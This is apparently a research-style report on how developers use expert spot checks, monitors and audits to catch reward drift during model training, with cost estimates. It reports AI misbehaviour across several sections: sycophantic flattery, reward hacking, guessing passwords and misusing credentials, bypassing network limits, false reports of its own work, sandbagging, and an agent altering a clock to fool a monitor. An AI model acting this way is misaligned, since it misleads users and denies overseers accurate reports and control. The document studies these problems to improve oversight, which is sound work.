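If raters are consistent but interpret the instructions differently, the rubric or the prompt needs revising. HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4% when there was medical uncertainty, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. Filling in missing context should therefore reduce disagreement, but not by much overall, because these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation depended on the particular combination of answer and criterion.

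Raters may also disagree about what makes an answer good, even when they understand the instructions and the facts in the same way. HealthBench lists risk tolerance among the causes of disagreement. One physician may want a chatbot to send a patient to the emergency department at the first warning sign, while another gives more weight to the cost of unnecessary visits. Neither is mistaken, and adding a third physician's vote would only hide the disagreement.

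Averaging the verdicts of raters who disagree can hide a change in the policy. Suppose training makes a policy more cautious. Half the panel prefers caution, and its acceptance rate rises from 60% to 80%, while the other half's falls from 80% to 60%. The average stays at 70%, even though every rater noticed the change. If raters who prefer caution make up 70% of the next panel, the average rises to 74% with no further change in the policy. The developer should keep the mix of raters constant, record each group's verdicts, and decide openly whose standard the policy should meet.

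Having several raters score each output is useful here because it shows how their opinions of the same answer differ. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* found that collecting more ratings per item was an efficient way to reach statistical significance with measures that compare whole distributions of ratings.

Raters can differ in strictness without having conflicting values. Arnal and colleagues found that the ten harshest and ten most lenient experts ranked the models in nearly the same order.

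### Errors that raters share

Independent mistakes average out as the sample grows, apart from the shrinkage they cause, but shared mistakes do not. If every expert misses a flaw that affects 10% of outputs, the acceptance rate will be 10 points too high whether there are 200 labels or 20,000. Agreement measures don't reveal the problem, because raters who miss the same flaw agree with each other.

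Training can make shared mistakes more common. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this in an early human study. The researchers trained small models on questions about long passages and on programming problems, using proxy scores meant to resemble human judgment. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers.

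| Task and proxy score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. The programming raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Many wrong programs passed every test the raters wrote, and wrong answers to the reading questions came with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence.

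A spot check could miss this kind of drift completely. Suppose 60% of programs are wrong both before and after training, but raters' acceptance rate for wrong programs rises by 18 percentage points. Their overall acceptance rate then rises by about 11 points. If the proxy score rises by the same amount, the measured gap stays the same, although the true gap has widened by about 11 points. Wen and colleagues warn that spot-checking a few examples can mislead developers in the same way.

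A later reply, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, challenges the original paper's training setup. The original code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, and the reward model did not receive the passages. The policy therefore had little to learn except how to sound persuasive. The reply reran the general reward model setting with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign of reward hacking. When trained with the shortened passages, the newer model learned little but still did not hack the reward. According to the reply, the original researchers defended the limited information as a realistic part of the design.

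The reply did not repeat the human study, so it does not weaken the original evidence that people made more mistakes on the trained models' answers. It does undermine the claim that ordinary preference training produces such models. The raters were also under unusual time pressure. Even before the models were trained, raters were wrong on more than 40% of the two-choice reading questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Experts with more time and better tools might be harder to mislead. The original study is good evidence that raters' error rates can change greatly during training, but weak evidence about how often they do.

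### Whether constant errors cancel out

A common reply is that rater error doesn't matter for drift as long as it stays constant. This is only partly true. If sensitivity and specificity are the same at both checkpoints, the measured drift is

$$\Delta G_{\text{measured}}=\Delta G+(2-s-c)\,\Delta q ,$$

where $\Delta G$ is the true drift and $\Delta q$ is the change in the share of good outputs. The error cancels completely only if quality has not changed. An improving policy can seem to drift, as the example based on METR's 68% baseline showed. A decline has the opposite effect. If quality falls by 10 points while the proxy rises by 10, the 85% raters would show 17 points of drift instead of 20, so constant error is tolerable for detecting a large divergence.

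Raters' error rates may not stay constant during training. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed most about the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. HealthBench's physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and disagreed mostly on borderline ones. Error rates will therefore probably change as training moves outputs toward or away from the borderline.

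Regrading saved outputs or using an unchanged baseline, as Stiennon and colleagues did, shows whether the raters have become stricter, but not whether the policy's new outputs have become harder to judge. To test that, a developer can give a random sample of accepted outputs from each checkpoint to a panel with more time and better tools, and compare how often the panel overturns the original verdict. With about 60 outputs from each checkpoint, this comparison would have 80% power to detect a rise in overturned verdicts from 10% to 30%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take nearly 700 outputs from each checkpoint.

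Inserting outputs with deliberate errors takes less work, but success at finding those errors may not carry over to the errors that training produces. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activations. It separated good programs from bad ones almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than guessing on the model Wen and colleagues had trained themselves. The slower panel should therefore examine outputs from the current policy.

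## What developers' own records show

Experts may sense that a model has a problem before anyone can measure it, and a spot check then helps only if the developer acts on their concerns. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT even though some of its expert testers had said the model felt "slightly off". The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company decided to release it.

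### The update that flattered users

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once. The update added one based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change in the update had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Tests of single changes can't reveal a combined effect, so the spot check has to use the model with all the changes.

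Most of the evidence before release came from proxies. Offline evaluations, which run a model through fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good, and OpenAI treats them as a proxy for usefulness. The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new model, and those users seemed to like it. These human judgments measured whether people enjoyed the answers, not whether the answers followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models, which discourage flattery. The expert testers came closest to providing gold labels. They were experienced model designers who knew the Model Spec well and spent significant time with each new model.

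The A/B test also overlapped with the training signal, because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training on clicks produces more flattery, and a test based on clicks records an improvement. The proxy and the check then rise together, so the gap between them stays near zero.

John Schulman, who worked on the original overoptimization experiment, suggested that flattery probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer (quoted in Lambert, 2025, *Sycophancy and the art of the model*). This is a reason to have experts grade answers to other people's prompts.

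OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but its hands-on testing did not explicitly address it, and some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no release test for flattery. Its research on related problems, such as emotional reliance, was not yet part of the release process, and the company had not made personal advice a primary focus.

A small sample could have been enough if experts had known what to look for. Suppose the update raised the share of flattering answers to personal questions from 10% to 25%. Experts who graded 100 answers from each version for flattery, without knowing which was which, would have had about an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. (OpenAI has not published the real rates.)

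OpenAI had to weigh vague doubts against many good results. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision. Lambert puts the number of signals in the hundreds and argues that researchers tend to trust what they can measure. But even a hundred good results provide almost no evidence about flattery if the tests don't measure it.

Lambert also wonders whether the new version was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the good average results were correct, and a larger sample of ordinary conversations would have confirmed them. OpenAI would have needed a separate sample of personal conversations to see the harm.

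OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday it could see from real use that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

Afterwards, OpenAI made problems with deception, reliability or personality possible grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It began adding tests for flattery to the release process, planned to let volunteers test some models early, and promised to give spot checks more weight. The new policy does not specify how many objections are enough to block a release. One workable rule would be to run a blind comparison of 100 answers from each version whenever two testers independently report the same concern, so that the developer has a measurement before it decides.

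### A habit that no single answer reveals

OpenAI's next problem would have been hard to find even if experts had perfectly graded every answer they read. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI notes in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that a single "little goblin" in an answer can be harmless or even charming. The problem was how often the creatures appeared, so an expert would be right to accept such an answer, and the habit could spread without lowering the gold average or changing the proxy–gold gap.

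OpenAI found the habit partly by luck. After users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates. If "goblin" had gone from 1 in 2,750 answers to 1 in 1,000, experts would have had to read about 26,000 answers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A program can count the word in every answer with little computation, but only after somebody suspects that word. Experts can notice the habit most easily by comparing a batch of answers with a batch from an earlier checkpoint, as with the friendly closing phrases that a biased judge rewarded.

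When mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI compared the personality styles that users could choose for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" style produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Relative to the number of responses, mentions were therefore

$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5}\approx 78$$

times as common in the Nerdy style as elsewhere. If 1 in 1,000 responses overall mentioned a goblin, the rate would be about 1 in 37 for Nerdy responses and 1 in 2,900 for the rest. A random sample of 200 responses would include about five Nerdy ones and would have only an 18% chance of containing any goblin. A sample of 200 Nerdy responses would contain about five goblins, which an attentive reader might well notice.

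To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature outputs higher. OpenAI didn't need expert labels for this comparison because it only had to show that the proxy favored an irrelevant feature. The percentage measures how consistent the preference was across datasets, but not how strong it was.

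The reward applied only to training in the Nerdy style, yet the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins spread beyond it. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. A developer who tracked only percentage growth would have seen little difference between the two, but the absolute rates indicated where the habit came from. OpenAI believes that reusing the model's own outputs as training examples can reinforce such a habit. It found many mentions of both creatures in the examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5, and identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics.

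The first measurement in November did not look especially alarming. OpenAI retired the Nerdy style in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Although it never had the Nerdy style, it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4.

As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction. An instruction like this changes what users see without retraining the model, so a developer who wants to know whether the model still tends to mention creatures has to sample outputs without it.

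### Four confirmed hacks in 4,352 runs

Users noticed both of these problems, but developers can also search their own training data for faults. The Accio Team's *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) describes such an audit for Occamy-1.0, a model trained for multi-step office tasks that involve files and software tools.

The audit had three stages. Fixed rules first flagged suspicious runs, including those that earned unusually high rewards for little work. Every run then received a review in the context of its task, and a second, independent review if the first found anything suspicious. Finally, the team compared the most serious verdicts with the raw record of the agent's actions. It confirmed a hack only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the grading. If evidence was missing, the case stayed "unknown" and went to human review.

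The latest audit confirmed four hacks in 4,352 runs, all from repeated attempts at the same task. The chance that a random check of 200 runs would have included at least one of them is about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{200}{4352}\right)^4\approx 17\%.$$

Raising that chance to 95% would have required about 2,300 runs, more than half of the total.

The four hacks came from one task, so they are closer to one finding than to four. Anyone who finds the first hack can look for the others among the remaining attempts at that task. But the result is also less certain. If the audit is treated as having found one faulty task, the 95% confidence interval for the average number of faulty tasks found in an audit of this size runs from nearly zero to 5.6. One faulty task is consistent with the Accio Team's conclusion that hacking in models of this size comes mainly from faulty tasks and grading systems rather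 than strategic deception, but it is weak evidence for it.

The count of four is a lower bound because it excludes the unknown cases and any hacks that the reviewers mistook for honest work. Even if experts read 200 random runs that the audit had cleared and found no hacks, there could still be up to about 60 among the rest, at 95% confidence by the rule of three.

A count of hacks also doesn't measure the proxy–gold gap. The Accio Team counts an ordinary error as a hack only if the agent uses it to influence the grading, but an honest mistake that earns full reward widens the gap just as much. For example, some of the computer-generated tasks required the agent to interpret images without a working tool, and the agent could earn a reward by making up a plausible answer.

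Impossible tasks can also lead a developer to train on hacks. Developers often select training tasks that a model passes some of the time. The Accio Team describes a task that required a broken tool. The agent could still pass by reading the service's database directly, and those passes made the task look suitable for training. Successful runs on tasks that should be impossible are therefore good candidates for expert labeling.

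### Human review in system cards

AI companies publish system cards, which document their tests of new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, is unusual because it describes human review of training. Experts read "hundreds of transcripts", chosen by a variety of methods, for the alignment assessment as a whole, and AI models helped review many more. Nobody can estimate a failure rate from this review without knowing how likely each transcript was to be chosen.

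Human readers found a serious problem relatively early in the training run. Some tasks showed the model a login screen but gave it no password, and training rewarded the model for guessing common passwords or creating new access keys. Anthropic then built a separate test with login screens. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess the credentials in every attempt, as did all the other production models tested. In a wider audit, Anthropic found that about half of its computer-use environments rewarded hacking or made it possible.

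The early warning came too late to prevent the behavior in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic removed the affected environments from future runs, but the finished model still guessed passwords. Earlier quality checks had missed the problem partly because they used older, less capable models that couldn't find some of the hacks. Anthropic also hadn't rechecked old environments after improving its methods.

Automatic classifiers screened far more of the training data than people could read. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic used summarizing software to review several hundred thousand training transcripts. The table shows the probability that a random sample of 200 episodes would include at least one case at the reported rates.

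| Model | Behavior | Share of episodes | Chance that 200 include one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | successfully bypassing network limits for a shortcut | about 0.01% | 2% |
| Mythos Preview | attempting this | about 0.05% | 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | rewarded cheating on coding tasks | about 0.06% | 11% |
| Occamy-1.0 | confirmed hacks | 0.09% | 17% |
| Mythos 5.1 | false report of its own work | 0.18% | 30% |
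| Mythos 5.1 | misuse of credentials, including attempts | 0.43% | 58% |
| Mythos 5.1 | attempted cheating, rewarded or not | about 20% | over 99% |

A spot check of 200 samples would usually miss rewarded cheating but would include about 40 attempts to cheat, so experts should record attempts even when they fail. Anthropic cautions that it is often unclear whether an attempt is bad and that attempt rates depend heavily on the tasks, so a developer should compare rates only on matched tasks.

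The credential figures show the danger of relying on a fixed set of tasks. The classifier never flagged Mythos 5.1 in environments that Anthropic had also used to train earlier models. The 0.43% rate comes from the full training mix, which included newer environments. A developer who always tests the same tasks can compare checkpoints but still miss a problem that new tasks introduced.

Classifiers also miss some kinds of hack. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes a test of the company's training monitor on a varied set of known hacks. The monitor flagged about 90% of them often enough that Anthropic would rate each as a severe issue if it emerged in training. It was unreliable when the model completed only the part of a task that would be graded, or stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grading model accepted it. A subject expert could catch the confident wrong answer.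 Dividing the number of detected hacks by 0.9 would not correct for these misses, because the 90% is a share of the hacks Anthropic chose to test and doesn't reflect how often each occurs in training.

Even when monitoring detects a warning sign, the developer may not know what it means. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw reward hacking that loosely resembled the risky behavior it later found in use. This raised some concern, but the company couldn't tell how the behavior would translate to real work, and it did not recognize the level of risk when it first deployed the model internally. After early internal use, it added training environments that penalized such behavior. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has also responded to a concern by pausing higher-risk training environments for several weeks and keeping some closed until people could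 review them.

### What self-reported incidents can establish

Developers choose which incidents to describe, and they have more reason to explain problems the public has already seen, such as the flattery and the goblins. Users would be less likely to notice a slow decline in the accuracy of specialist answers, and a developer that fixed one during training might never mention it.

Published incidents can't show how often spot checks work. Suppose a developer has 50 episodes of drift in a year. If its checks catch 40 early, ten reach users, and two of those may become public. If its checks catch only ten, 40 reach users, but perhaps still only two become public, so outsiders see the same number of failures in both cases.

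Even in a detailed system card, the developer chooses what to include. Before publishing the alignment section of its September card, Anthropic had another of its models compare the draft with internal discussions. The model's review described the draft as accurate but criticized some omissions, including two further observations by outside partners, which the card covered only in aggregate, and some known gaps in the tests. Anthropic replied that it needed third parties' approval to describe the partners' observations, and that it considered these observations less concerning than the incident it had reported. The review is a useful precaution, but Anthropic's own model wrote it and Anthropic chose to publish it.

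Outside readers can examine only what a company discloses. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that confusing wording and incomplete results in the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, make it unclear how often the model recognized that it was being tested.

Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators, rather than its own evaluations, caught several recent incidents, including one in which a model read files outside its test environment.

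Admissions that make a company look bad deserve more trust than its favorable statistics. OpenAI had little to gain by revealing that it had overruled its own testers, so that part of its account is probably reliable. Its explanation of the cause is weaker evidence, because OpenAI called it an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs-up reward.

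These incidents show that a developer can get a warning before release and not act on it, and that a fix can come one model too late. To learn how often either happens, outsiders would need a log of every scheduled check, including those that found nothing. Each entry would need to include the number of outputs read, how the developer chose them and what it did next.

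## What expert labels cost in money and time

How often a developer can consult experts depends mainly on how long they take to judge each output. Published grading times range from about a minute for a short legal question to more than ten hours for an attempt to reproduce a research paper. Few of these figures come from timing graders at work.

### How long one judgment takes

Patwardhan and colleagues have the best measurement of how long expert grading takes. Their graders compared finished work products, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, while software recorded the time. Assessing a task for the first time took 109 minutes on average, which comes to $86 at median US wages (about $47 an hour). That figure is probably too low because the project recruited highly experienced people, but its pay rates are not public. Each model needed 1,980 comparisons (220 tasks, three outputs per task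 and three graders per output), or about 2,000 expert hours even at one hour per comparison.

In the study by Arnal and colleagues, business experts needed an estimated five hours per question. Each question had six answers of about 7,500 words, so one answer took around 50 minutes. With two experts for each of 413 questions, the total exceeded 4,000 hours. The experts received a monthly stipend based on early-career salaries, but the paper gives no amount.

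Grading a codebase can take far longer. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to reproduce the results of machine learning papers. In early trials, experts needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. For a cost comparison, the researchers assumed 12 hours at a hypothetical $100 an hour.

Medical reviews tend to be shorter. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, planned 15 minutes for each physician's review of a case. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, had clinicians compare three to five AI-written medical notes, then write a scoring rubric for the case, which is more work than giving a verdict. For HealthBench, Borgohain and Mariathas count 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians, but they study disagreement and don't report what the work cost. At the low end, two legal experts working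 on *LexPilot* (2026) each spent 15 hours deciding whether 800 short consultations contained enough information.

| Source | What experts did | Time each | Basis for the time | Hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LexPilot* | checked a short legal consultation | 1.1 minutes | reported total | $15 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | reviewed a medical case | 15 minutes | planned | about 11,000 yen |
| Shah and colleagues | wrote a rubric for medical notes | 17.7 minutes | self-reported hours | $100 |
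| Arnal and colleagues | graded a long business answer | 50 minutes | estimated | not given |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | assessed a work product | 109 minutes | measured | $47, from median wages |
| Starace and colleagues | graded a reproduction attempt | 12 hours | assumed | $100, hypothetical |

METR's reviews don't provide the figures missing from this table. The maintainers who reviewed code for METR earned an hourly wage, plus a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. METR recorded how long each review took but published neither the times nor the wage. An earlier analysis, METR's *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025), roughly estimates how long a person would take to fix the code, not to review it. The estimates average 42 minutes for all the code changes reviewed and 26 minutes for those that passed the tests. For METR's *MALT dataset of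 natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), contractors and staff read 2,690 records of agents' work, but METR does not report the hours or the pay.

*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 agent runs, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. Arnal and colleagues' experts read and graded about 150 words a minute. At that pace, a 10,000-word transcript would take about 67 minutes.

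### A budget for 4,000 labels

The medical example used 200 labels at each of 20 checkpoints, or 4,000 in total. These would take about 330 hours at five minutes per label, 4,000 hours at one hour each, and 20,000 hours at five hours each. The table applies five hourly rates, two of which come from sources not yet mentioned. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR assumed $150 for skilled AI engineering, and *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 for oncologists.

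| Hourly rate | 5 minutes per label | 1 hour per label | 5 hours per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 (legal experts in China) | $5,000 | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| $47 (median US wages in the occupations tested) | $16,000 | $188,000 | $940,000 |
| $100 (clinicians) | $33,000 | $400,000 | $2 million |
| $150 (AI engineers) | $50,000 | $600,000 | $3 million |
| $500 (oncologists, upper end) | $167,000 | $2 million | $10 million |

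Five minutes may be too short for a medical answer. At the 15 minutes planned for *JHealthBench-L*, the labels would take 1,000 hours and cost about $100,000 at the clinicians' rate. Prediction-powered inference could roughly halve the number of labels needed, as long as the judge's scores stay well correlated with the experts' verdicts.

The table also leaves out recruiting and training. Training was the largest single cost in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026), where annotators corrected model-written descriptions of videos. A developer that replaces its experts halfway through a run would have to pay much of this cost again.

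### How far the policy moves while experts read

If training passes one checkpoint a day and experts take a week to grade each sample, the grades for checkpoint 10 arrive when the policy has reached checkpoint 17. In the medical example, the gap grew from 5 to 14 points between checkpoints 5 and 10, or 1.8 points per checkpoint. At that rate, it would be about 27 points by the time the developer learned that it had been 14. If training passed a checkpoint every 12 hours, the run would end before the grades arrived.

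Small models can change even faster. Li and colleagues' training steps took about three minutes each, so a week of training would cover about 3,360 steps. In the training experiments with a known true score, every sign of drift whose timing was reported appeared within the first 500 steps, which would take about 25 hours at that pace. Larger models take longer per step, so the developer should compare grading time with the speed of its own run.

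A slow panel can also build up a backlog. If the same experts need a week for each sample, and a new sample arrives every day, they will finish the tenth sample in the tenth week. To keep up, the developer would have to use seven such panels or sample only one checkpoint in seven.

The number of experts needed for next-day results depends on how long each judgment takes. If each expert can grade for six hours a day, 200 five-minute judgments take three people and 200 one-hour judgments take 34. Five-hour judgments take 200 people, because each person can finish only one a day. Testing the judgments with e-values as they arrive could shorten the wait somewhat.

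### Ways to save expert time

**Reading excerpts.** Suppose each transcript has 10,000 words, and each faulty one has a single fault at a random place. Experts could read 200 transcripts in full, or 1,000 random excerpts of 2,000 words from different transcripts. Either way, they would read 2 million words and find about the same number of faults on average. But someone reading an excerpt can't notice that an agent's final report contradicts what it did much earlier, or judge whether the work as a whole is acceptable.

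METR tested automatic monitors with and without access to the agents' written reasoning. Hiding the reasoning made little difference to detecting reward hacking, which usually shows up in an agent's actions, although METR had few examples. Hiding it made the monitors clearly worse at detecting *sandbagging*, which is deliberate underperformance.

Starace and colleagues split the requirements for their 20 papers into rubrics with 8,316 pass-or-fail items in total. They thought an expert who knew the paper could check each item in under 15 minutes. With an average of 416 items per paper, grading one submission could take up to 104 hours. Splitting lets several people share the work but doesn't necessarily reduce the total. Writing each rubric also took many tens of hours, which is worthwhile only if the developer will use the same tasks repeatedly.

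Shah and colleagues had clinicians spend 919 hours writing rubrics, which a model then used to score seven versions of a note-writing system without further expert grading. They also had a model write rubrics, which cost about $0.02 each instead of $29.50. For the first four versions of the system, the note rankings from different clinicians' rubrics agreed more with each other (a median rank correlation of 0.47 to 0.57) than with those from the model's rubrics (0.34 to 0.44). For the last three versions, rankings from the model's rubrics agreed with the clinicians' (0.42 to 0.46) at least as well as the clinicians' agreed with each other (0.38 to 0.43).

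This convergence occurred partly because agreement among the clinicians' own rubrics fell as most notes became good and harder to rank. More importantly for a spot check, a score that a model assigns is still a proxy score, even when a clinician wrote the rubric.

**Summarizing transcripts.** METR also had a model cut the agents' reasoning to at most half its length, and the monitors performed about as well as before. This only indirectly supports giving experts summaries, because the monitors still saw the agents' actions in full and METR did not test human readers. A summary could omit the step that was wrong. A developer could test summaries by having one group of experts grade 60 runs from summaries and another group grade the same runs in full, then comparing how long each group took and how many serious faults each missed.

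**Screening with a model first.** *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that adding checks by two models before human verification would cut the manual work on 10,000 scanned medical forms from 74 hours to 26.7. Running the models also costs money, so the total cost would fall by about half, from $1,480 to $722. Copying answers from a form is easier than judging quality, so the saving may not carry over to expert grading.

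*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives an internal estimate that a trained rater takes six to eight minutes to score the quality of a five-minute conversation, so three raters need about 35 hours in total for 100 conversations. With a model as the main judge, the team expects to audit 1,000 conversations a week without adding raters. People would still review two disputed aspects of quality in full and spot-check 10% of the rest.

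METR measured how much misbehavior its monitors miss when screening runs. With false alarms on 5% of harmless runs, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging. Its monitors also missed some obvious cases. In one, an agent altered the clock so that its program appeared to run 1,000 times faster, and a weaker monitor gave the run a suspicion score of zero.

The 5% false-alarm rate suited the number of runs METR's researchers could review. In a pool of 100,000 mostly good medical answers, it would produce about 5,000 false alarms. Reading them all at five minutes each would take over 400 hours for a single checkpoint, more than the 330 hours budgeted for the whole run, so the developer would have to sample the flagged answers as well as the unflagged ones.

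The developer could use the same 4,000 labels on fewer checkpoints, such as five with 800 labels each. The chance of detecting a 9-point drift between two checkpoints would rise from 44% to about 95%. But in a run of 10,400 steps, the checks would be 2,080 steps apart instead of 520, and the same panel would take four times as long to grade each sample. So this plan suits slow drift better than fast drift.

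### Whether money or experts run out first

If a training stage costs $100 million, 4,000 one-hour judgments at $100 an hour would add 0.4% to the cost. Even 4,000 five-hour judgments at the oncologists' rate would add only 10%. The price of labels is therefore a weak reason for a large developer to skip the checks. For a small research group, however, the $33,000 for the cheapest medical labels could easily exceed the cost of training a small model.

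People usually reply that qualified experts and calendar time are scarcer than money. Shah and colleagues' 20 clinicians worked a total of 919 hours over five months, or about two hours a week each. At that pace, 4,000 hours of grading would take nearly two years. The clinicians might have worked more if the project had needed it, so a developer might be able to get the grading done faster.

*Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) also describes large-scale expert labeling as difficult because few experts are available, whereas crowdworkers finished each of its labeling studies within two days. Fatigue can limit how much each expert labels in a day. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) limited image experts to 30 images a day for this reason. Arnal and colleagues warn that adding new models to their evaluation gets harder as they lose access to the original experts. Losing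 those experts would also make drift harder to measure.

HealthBench shows that a large project can recruit many specialists. If each of its 186 physicians worked for one hour, they could produce over 2,200 five-minute labels, enough for 11 checkpoints. When the labels are quick and the profession is large, the main difficulty is probably organizing the work in advance. For five-hour judgments in a narrow specialty, the developer may not find 200 suitable people at any price it would consider.

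Slow grading can also cost far more than the labels. If the developer learns at checkpoint 17 that it should have stopped at checkpoint 10, returning to checkpoint 10 discards seven of the 20 checkpoints, or $35 million of training if the cost is spread evenly. With next-day grades, it would discard only one, worth $5 million. At $100 an hour, a panel of 34 experts grading six hours a day throughout the 20-day run would cost about $400,000. The panel could return 200 one-hour judgments each day, but the developer would have to recruit and train it before the run began.
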